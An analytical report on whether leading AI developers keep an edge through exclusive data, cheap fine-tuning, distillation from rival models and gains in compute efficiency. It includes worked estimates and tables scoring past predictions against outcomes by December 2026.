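Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that began in 2008, did much to weaken the advantage of private data collections. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of the archive made up more than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama model. Any developer could download the same raw text, though filtering it well took skill and computing power.

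Website owners then began to object. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked these files over time for 14,000 web domains used in three public training collections. In mid-2023 the files fully barred at least one AI-related crawler from about 1% of the text. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and for the largest and most important sites it had risen from under 3% to 20–33%.

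At first the restrictions hurt the best-known developers most. Longpre and colleagues found that owners of the largest sites in one collection barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. Lesser-known companies could therefore collect more without breaking the sites' rules. Most of that difference may since have disappeared. In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's, though they counted sites rather than text. About a quarter of the top thousand sites blocked OpenAI, as did 55% of news outlets with a strong record for factual reporting.

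Other owners have little reason to block crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18 of 569 startups, or 3.2%, blocked a training crawler in their files, as read on 7 October 2026. These companies want people to find them, so the result does not mean that publishers have relented.

The restrictions could still have protected the leaders in another way, because established developers had collected the text before the rules changed, but public archives had collected it too. More than a fifth of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a free collection of educational pages, came from sites that by August 2025 blocked Common Crawl from those same pages. A newcomer can still download the old copies but loses new material from those sites.

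Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much the blocked text matters. They trained one model on all of FineWeb-Edu and another on a version that excluded sites that had opted out by January 2025, which removed 8% of the text. The first model averaged 42.5 on ten tests of general knowledge, and the second averaged 42.8. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6. They think the removals made so little difference because other sites repeat the same facts. In biomedicine, however, leaving out major publishers made the models worse. The models had only 1.5 billion weights, and a frontier model might make better use of rare material, so blocked text may still be valuable to the leaders.

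When publishers block AI crawlers, a licence can give one company access that its rivals lack. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers and refused others, which they attributed to licensing agreements. If Fan and colleagues are right about news, this access should add little to a model's general ability, though it may help a chatbot answer questions about current events. Exclusive rights to medical or scientific text would probably be worth more.

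### Experts and training environments

When developers began to train reasoning models, they needed many tasks that software could grade, which training environments provide. In a typical environment, the model receives a program with a bug and a set of tools, and software tests each of its many attempts to fix it. The model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, so the task must be difficult but possible. Other environments imitate office work, with copies of spreadsheets or travel websites.

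Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter and found that tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

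Developers also pay for expert judgment. In October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which finds such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

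Casado and Lauten's first point applies here, since data now costs much more than a web crawl. But rising costs need not weaken the leaders, because they can favor whoever has the most money, as long as the data keeps improving the product. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, June 2025) listed "Data is a Moat" among its themes.

But the data vendors sell to almost everyone. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, wrote that developers of open models were adopting the services Mercor had built for the leading laboratories. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor alone was earning more than twice that amount. Chinese developers also have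 local suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) per task, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

Political pressure could stop US companies from supplying data to Chinese AI developers. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that a senior member of Congress wants vendors to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. Even so, The Information reported that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

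A leader can pay for exclusive tasks, but Barber and Denain found that they cost four to five times as much as shared ones. At $1,000 per shared task, 10,000 tasks would cost $10 million shared and $40–50 million exclusive. Rivals can still commission similar tasks elsewhere, so the extra money mainly delays them. Paying for exclusivity also may not keep the data secret. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that four terabytes of data leaked from the data company Mercor, and that Meta then suspended its work with the company.

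Using the tasks may cost more than buying them. Mechanize, a company that argues for higher spending on tasks, assumes in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a developer makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. At five uses each, 10,000 tasks would need $24 million of compute. A follower that buys the same tasks as a leader may therefore be unable to use them as fully.

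### Records of real use

Coding agents produce another kind of data. A user asks for a change to a program, the agent edits files and runs tests, and the user accepts the result, corrects it or gives up. If the terms of use permit it, the developer can turn the job into a new training task or use the user's reaction to score the agent's work. The developer also learns which jobs people want done. Lambert, writing for Interconnects, called this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate open-weight ones.

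The claim is plausible for several reasons. Coding meets two of Ng's conditions, because it has many rare cases and changes whenever software does. Barber and Denain report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use data from its users to build training tasks. Closed developers also appear to have far more paying users. All of China's AI models together brought in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic reported between them, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Revenue exaggerates the difference in use if Chinese services charge less. But a developer that publishes its weights normally gets no data from people who run them on their own machines.

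The prices followers pay suggest they value such records. Huxiu reported that some records of user behaviour sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $450), and complete records of a work process for about 10,000 yuan. The founder of one profitable application company asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the friend suggested selling the company's data instead.

But those sales also show that followers can get usage data without having users. At the lower prices, 10,000 records cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million, which a serious developer can afford. A million records would cost $150 million to $450 million if the price held, and the buyer would need new ones as software changed. Followers can therefore buy a sample much more easily than they can match a continuous supply. They can also hire experts to imitate users, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Businesses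 that adapt an open model keep their own records and can use them to improve the model.

So far, benchmark results count against the claim that usage data gave the leaders a growing advantage. Such an advantage should have appeared first in coding, where their agents had the most users, but Dborin found that open models had closed most of their lag there. However, public tests may miss the kind of reliability that a model learns from its users. A fair experiment would give two copies of one model the same training budget, one with usage records and the other with purchased tasks, and compare them on unfamiliar jobs. Without such a result, Lambert's explanation is plausible but unproven.

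### Verdict for each kind of data

| Kind of data | Did exclusive access protect the leaders by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Older consumer records, such as clicks and payments | No, for language models. They may still protect search, advertising and other services built on them. |
| Public web text | No. Free archives gave followers much the same material, and later restrictions did not remove the old copies. |
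| Licensed text | Probably little in general ability. It may matter more in medicine and other specialised fields. |
| Expert work and training environments | Partly. Followers can buy them, but leaders can buy more, pay for temporary exclusivity and afford the compute to use them. |
| Records of real use | Unproven. Leaders have a larger and fresher supply, but followers can buy samples, and the lag in coding tests shrank. |

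## Cheap fine-tuning and learning from rivals' models

A follower that cannot match the leaders' spending on data can fine-tune a model whose weights are available, or train its own model on a stronger model's answers. Both methods became very cheap in the spring of 2023, and an engineer at Google concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. Followers have since used both methods to catch up, but no follower has taken the lead through either.

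### The Google memo

Daniel identified the engineer as Luke Sernau, who published the memo inside Google in early April 2023. The leaked copy mentions an event of 15 April, so someone probably updated it. An anonymous person shared it on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad published it on 4 May after confirming it was genuine. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion, not Google's.

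Sernau was reacting to seven weeks of events. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and about a week later the weights leaked. LLaMA was a base model that nobody had trained to hold a conversation. Volunteers and academics quickly did that work:

- On 12 March a programmer ran LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, though too slowly for practical use.
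- On 13 March Stanford University released Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Another programmer showed how to do the training in hours on one consumer graphics card.
- On 30 March researchers from several universities released Vicuna, which had 13 billion weights and cost $300 to train. They used conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.
- On 3 April a group at Berkeley released Koala, which cost $100. More than half the time, people comparing it with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference.
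- On 15 April the Open Assistant project released a model that people preferred to ChatGPT 48.3% of the time.

Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. His precedent was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and modify, which had drawn far more outside development than OpenAI's DALL-E. But he was more cautious than his memo's title suggests, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether language models would follow the same course.

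He made several predictions that could come true or fail separately. He expected free models to soon close the small remaining gap in quality, and small models that many people improved quickly to beat giant ones in the long run. He thought cheap improvements would accumulate until retraining a model from scratch was hardly worthwhile. He said Google should not expect to catch up with open source, and that open source would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless the company changed its stance. He also expected people to stop paying for restricted models and departing staff to take secrets with them, but those predictions concern customers and talent more than fine-tuning.

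In their introduction to the memo, Patel and Ahmad said that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it, but they left their reasons for a separate article. In July 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he disagreed with the memo's conclusions, although he had not read it in detail.

### How low-rank adaptation works

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, was the method that most impressed Sernau. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft had introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). A language model stores its weights in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns a list x of 4,096 numbers into a new list, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning can change any of W's 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries.

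LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes

Wx + BAx

and training changes only A and B. Together these hold 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer than W. The number 8 is the rank of the update. It means that the correction can shift the output in at most eight independent directions. For a square matrix of width n and an update of rank r, the saving is n/(2r), so a rank-1 update to the same matrix would be 2,048 times smaller than W.

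LoRA reduces the memory and computation needed for fine-tuning by much less than it reduces the number of trainable weights, because the computer must still hold W in memory and run every training example through it. Hu and colleagues reported that for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed for training by a factor of only three. LoRA does not reduce the resources needed for pretraining.

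### Why cheap updates did not add up to a frontier model

Sernau expected the updates to accumulate. One group could add instruction-following, another dialogue and another reasoning, and although each update had a low rank, their sum could have a higher one. This is mathematically correct, because the rank of a sum can be as high as the individual ranks added together. In principle, 512 updates of rank 8 could change a matrix of width 4,096 in every direction. But together those updates would contain 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the matrix itself, so they would no longer reduce the amount to be trained. Separately trained updates can also interfere with one another.

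The rank of a fine-tuning update limits how freely it can change a model, but what the model learns depends on the training examples. A few hundred dollars of fine-tuning can teach a model the form of a helpful answer, but not the knowledge that comes from pretraining on a trillion tokens.

An update also fits only the weights it was trained with, so developers have to repeat the fine-tuning when a better base model appears. Sernau thought this would discourage them from starting again, since they would lose all their improvements. But the gain from a better base model was large enough to justify the loss, and developers of open models kept training new ones. The leaders could also fine-tune, and they started from stronger models.

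Open developers therefore did not keep to small models. Sernau had advised Google to pay attention to models with fewer than 20 billion weights. By July 2026, according to Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, the largest open models had more than two trillion, and just loading Kimi K3 took a full server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Small models did become much better. Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year, but by then the newest frontier models are better still.

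### An early test of imitation

Many of the 2023 models, including Vicuna, learned partly from ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as the leak, tested how much a model can gain that way. Several of the researchers had earlier used this approach to build Koala.

They fine-tuned base models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on ChatGPT outputs, varying the training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They had paid raters compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's, and ran standard tests of knowledge, programming and factual accuracy.

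Raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On the standard tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless their training data contained many similar tasks. Adding more imitation data barely helped and sometimes made factual accuracy worse, but using a larger base model did help. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and raters notice style faster than they can check facts.

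This undermines much of Sernau's evidence, because the Koala and Open Assistant figures also measured which answers raters preferred. Vicuna's makers used GPT-4 as the judge, a method Sernau himself called suspect.

Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked much better when it targeted a specific task. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling those in a particular factual test closed much of the gap with ChatGPT on that test. They concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitating ChatGPT broadly. The result applies to small models and modest amounts of data, and later work with stronger student models achieved more.

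### How the memo scores

| Sernau's prediction | Verdict in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free models would quickly close the gap in quality | Partly right | By Epoch AI's measure an open-weight model matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, but Sernau was counting in weeks, and closed models had new leads by the end of 2024. |
| Small models, improved quickly, would beat giant ones | Wrong | The best open models grew to trillions of weights. |
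| Cheap updates would make full retraining hard to justify | Wrong | Open developers repeatedly trained new base models. |
| Small, carefully chosen datasets would matter more than large ones | Partly right | They proved effective in post-training, but did not replace pretraining on huge collections of text. |
| Google should not expect to catch up with open source | Wrong | Google and OpenAI held the top ECI scores at the end of 2025. |
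| Meta would be the clear winner, because outsiders were improving its models for free | Partly right | LLaMA was the usual starting point in 2023, but Lambert and Brand describe much of today's research as built around Alibaba's small Qwen models. |
| Closed developers could not stop unsanctioned use, because people would turn to free models | Partly right | Free models did spread advanced abilities, including hacking skills, but usually some months after closed ones had them. |
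| Open source would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless OpenAI changed its stance | Too vague to score | It had not happened, but "eventually" sets no deadline. OpenAI also released some open-weight models and kept its best ones closed, so it is unclear whether it had changed its stance. |

Sernau was most accurate about what would become cheap and available. He was wrong about who would build the strongest models, largely because he treated the leaders' models as if they would not keep improving.

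### What distillation has achieved

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger model called the teacher. In the original method, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns. If a sentence could continue with "park", "vet" or "farm", the teacher might give these words 50%, 30% and 15%, and the student learns all three figures. A company that uses a rival's chatbot normally gets only the finished text, so it trains its student on that text instead. Epoch AI notes that people now call both methods distillation, although the second is a looser use of the word.

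A model can still learn a lot from another model's finished text if the text includes the intermediate steps. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights, on worked solutions from three commercial models with fine-tuning it on questions and final answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, final answers raised the score from 0.76% to 3.43%, while worked solutions raised it to between 51.75% and 54.78%. On the harder MATH test, final answers raised the score from 1.01% to 11.25%, and worked solutions raised it to between 12.09% and 16.33%. The steps added about 50 points on GSM8K but at most about five on MATH. Summaries of the teacher model's reasoning helped less than the full version, which gives closed developers a reason to show only summaries.

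DeepSeek obtained much better results from stronger students. In January 2025 it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, that is 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI lists the scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, on MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Billions of weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
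|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The teacher, R1, is larger than the table suggests because it uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. The 32B student came within ten points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it scored less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

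Epoch AI estimated how much compute distillation saves by comparing these students with models trained in the ordinary way. A distilled model needed several times less pretraining compute to reach the same GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach the same MATH score. This gap suggests that the saving depends heavily on what the training examples cover, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks with six times fewer tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing the two preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

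One of these figures measures a reduction in data and the other a reduction in weights, and other improvements contributed to Olmo 3's result. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capability several-fold. If a follower has a tenth of a leader's compute and distillation makes it go three times as far, the follower still has the equivalent of less than a third of the leader's compute. This gain is substantial, but it leaves most of the leaders' advantage at the frontier in place.

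At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize assumed for reinforcement learning, 4 billion tokens of text would cost $60,000. A leader may have spent far more on the tasks and experiments that produced the abilities those tokens demonstrate.

### Where distillation stops helping

The DeepSeek scores show that small student models lose the harder skills first. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

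It's also unclear how to choose a teacher. Lambert and Brand point out that researchers have repeatedly failed to show that the strongest model in a field is the best teacher for it. One of the best public collections of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old model by the standards of 2026, and attempts to improve on that collection with newer models' answers have disappointed. The student's earlier training may have to suit the teacher's way of reasoning. If so, a follower can't count on improving its model by buying answers from each better model that comes out.

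Reinforcement learning makes distillation less useful in another way. A student model can learn the beginnings of a skill from a teacher's examples, but most further progress comes from its own attempts. The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued that this makes distillation more valuable, because a follower can use a leader's model to score those attempts. Lambert disagrees. A large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, and sending them all to a closed model would be slow and very expensive. A developer's own smaller grader might work just as well.

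Thompson's mechanism is real, at least on a small scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. But Anthropic counted about 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges for all purposes. Even if each exchange had graded one attempt, together they would have covered less than 1% of a training run with 20 million attempts. The exchanges could have been more useful as training data for DeepSeek's own grader.

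The most important limit of distillation is that the student model needs a stronger teacher. A developer that leads in every field has no rival to learn from, and a follower loses its best teacher when the leader withholds a model. Lambert and Brand thought in July 2026 that leaders were already doing this, with the strongest models for cybersecurity and biology open only to selected users. Distillation can therefore shorten a follower's lag behind the leaders' public models without revealing much about what the leaders have kept private.

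### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI warned members of Congress that DeepSeek was trying to replicate American models, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude, against its terms of service, to train their own models. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The requests focused on programming, the use of software tools and reasoning over long tasks. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

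Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and Lambert thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's exchanges would total only 1.5 billion tokens. Distillation from Claude therefore plausibly contributed to MiniMax's progress, but it is a much less likely explanation for DeepSeek's.

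Reuters reported that the three companies did not immediately respond. Much of the early criticism concerned Anthropic's own conduct. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the copying took place or how well it worked, though it may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves.

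In a letter that Reuters saw in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known effort to extract Claude's capabilities, as Freifeld reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, Anthropic alleged five campaigns involving nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

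Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) describes another allegation from the September report. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the electronics company Xiaomi had passed their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. If that is correct, these companies combined realistic questions from their customers with answers from a leader's model, both of which are scarce kinds of data.

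US officials joined the dispute in July by accusing Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who saw no evidence for the charge and pointed out that a model's output is not under copyright.

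The employee's argument makes it very unlikely that Fable 5 was the main source of K3's abilities, because pretraining alone takes weeks or months. It does not rule out distillation from earlier Claude models or a short round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers near the end of K3's training.

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce made the same point about timing and called the accusations baseless. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named no companies. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. Chen and Li objected in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the agencies had published no evidence, and quoted the ministry's description of distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere (*China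 dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). At the end of the month OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Whether the companies trained on Claude's answers is a separate question from how much they gained. On the first, Anthropic has given specific figures and said that it traced the requests with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check its records and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. On the second, it wrote that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but a count of exchanges cannot establish that. Testing this properly would mean training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and Brand doubts that any company involved would publish such a test.

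The indirect evidence is mixed. Lambert and Brand argue that if distillation were enough, any developer could catch up with GLM or Kimi by training on their outputs, and few have. But Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted that this would slow their progress. If he was right about the slowdown, distillation gives followers an advantage over competitors that refuse to use it.

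## Getting the same capability from less compute

Unlike distillation, which helps a follower only while somebody else has a stronger model, better training methods reduce the compute needed by every developer that can use them. After the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, many investors and politicians concluded that such methods would make huge amounts of compute unnecessary. The compute needed for a fixed capability has since kept falling, probably several-fold a year. But the leaders use the same efficiency gains to build stronger models, so these gains have helped followers catch up without putting them ahead.

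### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with benchmark scores close to those of OpenAI's o1. The following Monday, investors sold technology shares, fearing that a cheap Chinese model threatened the companies that dominated AI. The chip designer Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) put the loss across US stocks at $1 trillion. President Trump saw a benefit for American companies. According to The Hill's *Trump*, he said that instead of spending "billions and billions", they would spend less and "hopefully" reach the same solution.

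R1 did use much less compute than its rival. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* worked out the total from DeepSeek's technical reports. R1 started from a base model called V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so pretraining needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

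Reinforcement learning added roughly 0.6 × 10^24, for a total of about 4 × 10^24. Epoch AI later put o1 at 4 × 10^25, ten times as much, but called this a speculative guess. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute in post-training.

### What the $6 million paid for

Headlines put the cost of training at about $6 million. V3's pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.3 million at $2 an hour, and Epoch AI guessed that turning V3 into R1 cost another $1 million. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that this last step cost $294,000. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* pointed out that this figure left out the much larger cost of V3, but ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated it as proof that training need not be expensive.

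The $6 million was a credible price for the chip time of the final training runs, but it excluded staff, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation. They put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million. V3's training run used 2,048 chips, or about 4% of that stock. The estimates come from outsiders, but Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found a similar pattern at two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai.

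DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which made R1 look nearly 30 times as efficient. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3's low cost was unsurprising. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so matching the previous year's American leaders should cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than those leaders, which he thought should halve the cost again. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quoted him as saying that a model eight times cheaper would therefore have been "on trend". He also thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.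 Amodei had reasons to play down a competitor, but Epoch AI, which sells no models, independently placed DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American developers in the efficiency of its methods.

### What developers did with the savings

Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that several developers would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply. He also expected several, probably including DeepSeek, to spend much more to train much more powerful models. Patel and colleagues likewise expected developers to reinvest their savings. They pointed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. The rental price of Nvidia's chips was already rising because DeepSeek's models had created new demand.

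Amodei's forecast was right. OpenAI's o3 far outperformed R1 within three months, and cheaper models matched R1 that same year. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, American companies were building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Trump was right that the same solution would get cheaper, but wrong that American companies would therefore spend less.

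Patel and colleagues also predicted that later catch-ups would take longer than R1's. They thought R1 had caught up quickly because reasoning models were new and the early improvements were easy. The 17-benchmark comparison shows a wider gap since R1, but Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the same firm in 2026, found that catch-up times had shortened. Patel and colleagues didn't specify a measure, so their prediction is too vague to score.

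### The access effect and the performance effect

A 2023 paper had already explained why cheaper training need not remove the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described training as two conversions. Money buys a number of operations, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips. Training then turns those operations into performance, at a rate that depends on the methods. If i is the investment, f_h the first conversion and f_a the second, performance is

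p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The amount of computation per dollar from chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy every nine months. Together, such gains cut the cost of training one standard image classifier from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let the developers with the most money go further than before, because the same amount of money buys more performance (the performance effect).

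Suppose a leader can buy 100 units of compute, a follower can buy 10, and some capability needs 100. If methods become six times as efficient each year and neither budget changes, the capability needs about 17 units after one year and about 3 after two. The follower reaches it during the second year. But by the end of that year, the leader's 100 units do as much as 3,600 would have done at the start and the follower's 10 do as much as 360, so the leader still has ten times the effective compute.

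Pilz and colleagues identified one situation in which the follower catches up. If performance has a ceiling, the leader stops improving while the access effect continues. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute could improve them only slightly. Benchmarks also have a ceiling, because no model can score above 100%. Two models can therefore get almost identical results on an old test while differing greatly on harder work, which is one reason to distrust a lag measured on a nearly solved benchmark.

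The paper gave no deadlines, so the fairest test is whether its expectations held over the next three years:

| Expectation in the 2023 paper | Verdict in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More developers would reach any given capability over time | Right | Followers repeatedly matched earlier leading models with less compute. |
| The developers with the most compute would usually reach new capabilities first | Right | Large, well-funded developers introduced reasoning models and reliable agents. Among those developers, the best model was not always the one with the most training compute. |
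| Rising investment would extend the leaders' advantage in the near future | Wrong on most measures | Investment rose steeply, but the average gap between open-weight and closed models on the ECI stayed at about 7 or 8 points. |
| Leaders would keep their new methods secret, so the methods would spread only through leaks or independent discovery | Partly right | OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, but DeepSeek published many of its own methods. |

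Pilz and colleagues were therefore right about who would lead, but overestimated how much extra money would increase the lead.

### How long a follower needs

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the lag. Suppose a leader reaches some level of capability today using C operations, and has R times the follower's compute. The follower can afford C/R. Efficiency improves g-fold a year and the follower's budget grows h-fold a year. After t years the follower needs only C/g^t operations and can afford (C/R) × h^t. It reaches the leader's level when the two are equal, which happens when (g × h)^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

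t = ln R / ln(g × h).

With R = 10, g = 6 and a constant budget (h = 1), the follower needs about 15 months. If its budget triples each year (h = 3), it needs about 10 months. Such growth would not be unusual in the industry, since the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year.

The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so it grows slowly as the compute gap widens. With g = 6 and h = 3, raising the leader's compute advantage from tenfold to twentyfold adds only three months, and a hundredfold advantage gives a lag of 19 months. This may partly explain why the leaders' enormous spending has not put them much further ahead.

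The formula estimates when the follower will match today's best model, not when it will catch up with the leader. If both budgets grow at the same rate, R stays at ten and the lag does not change.

The estimate also depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- The follower starts with methods as good as the leader's. If they are six months behind, the ten-month estimate rises to 13.
- Efficiency improves steadily, and at the same rate for large and small training runs.
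- The follower trains its own model without learning from the leader's outputs.
- R is the ratio of training compute, which may differ from the ratio of total research budgets.

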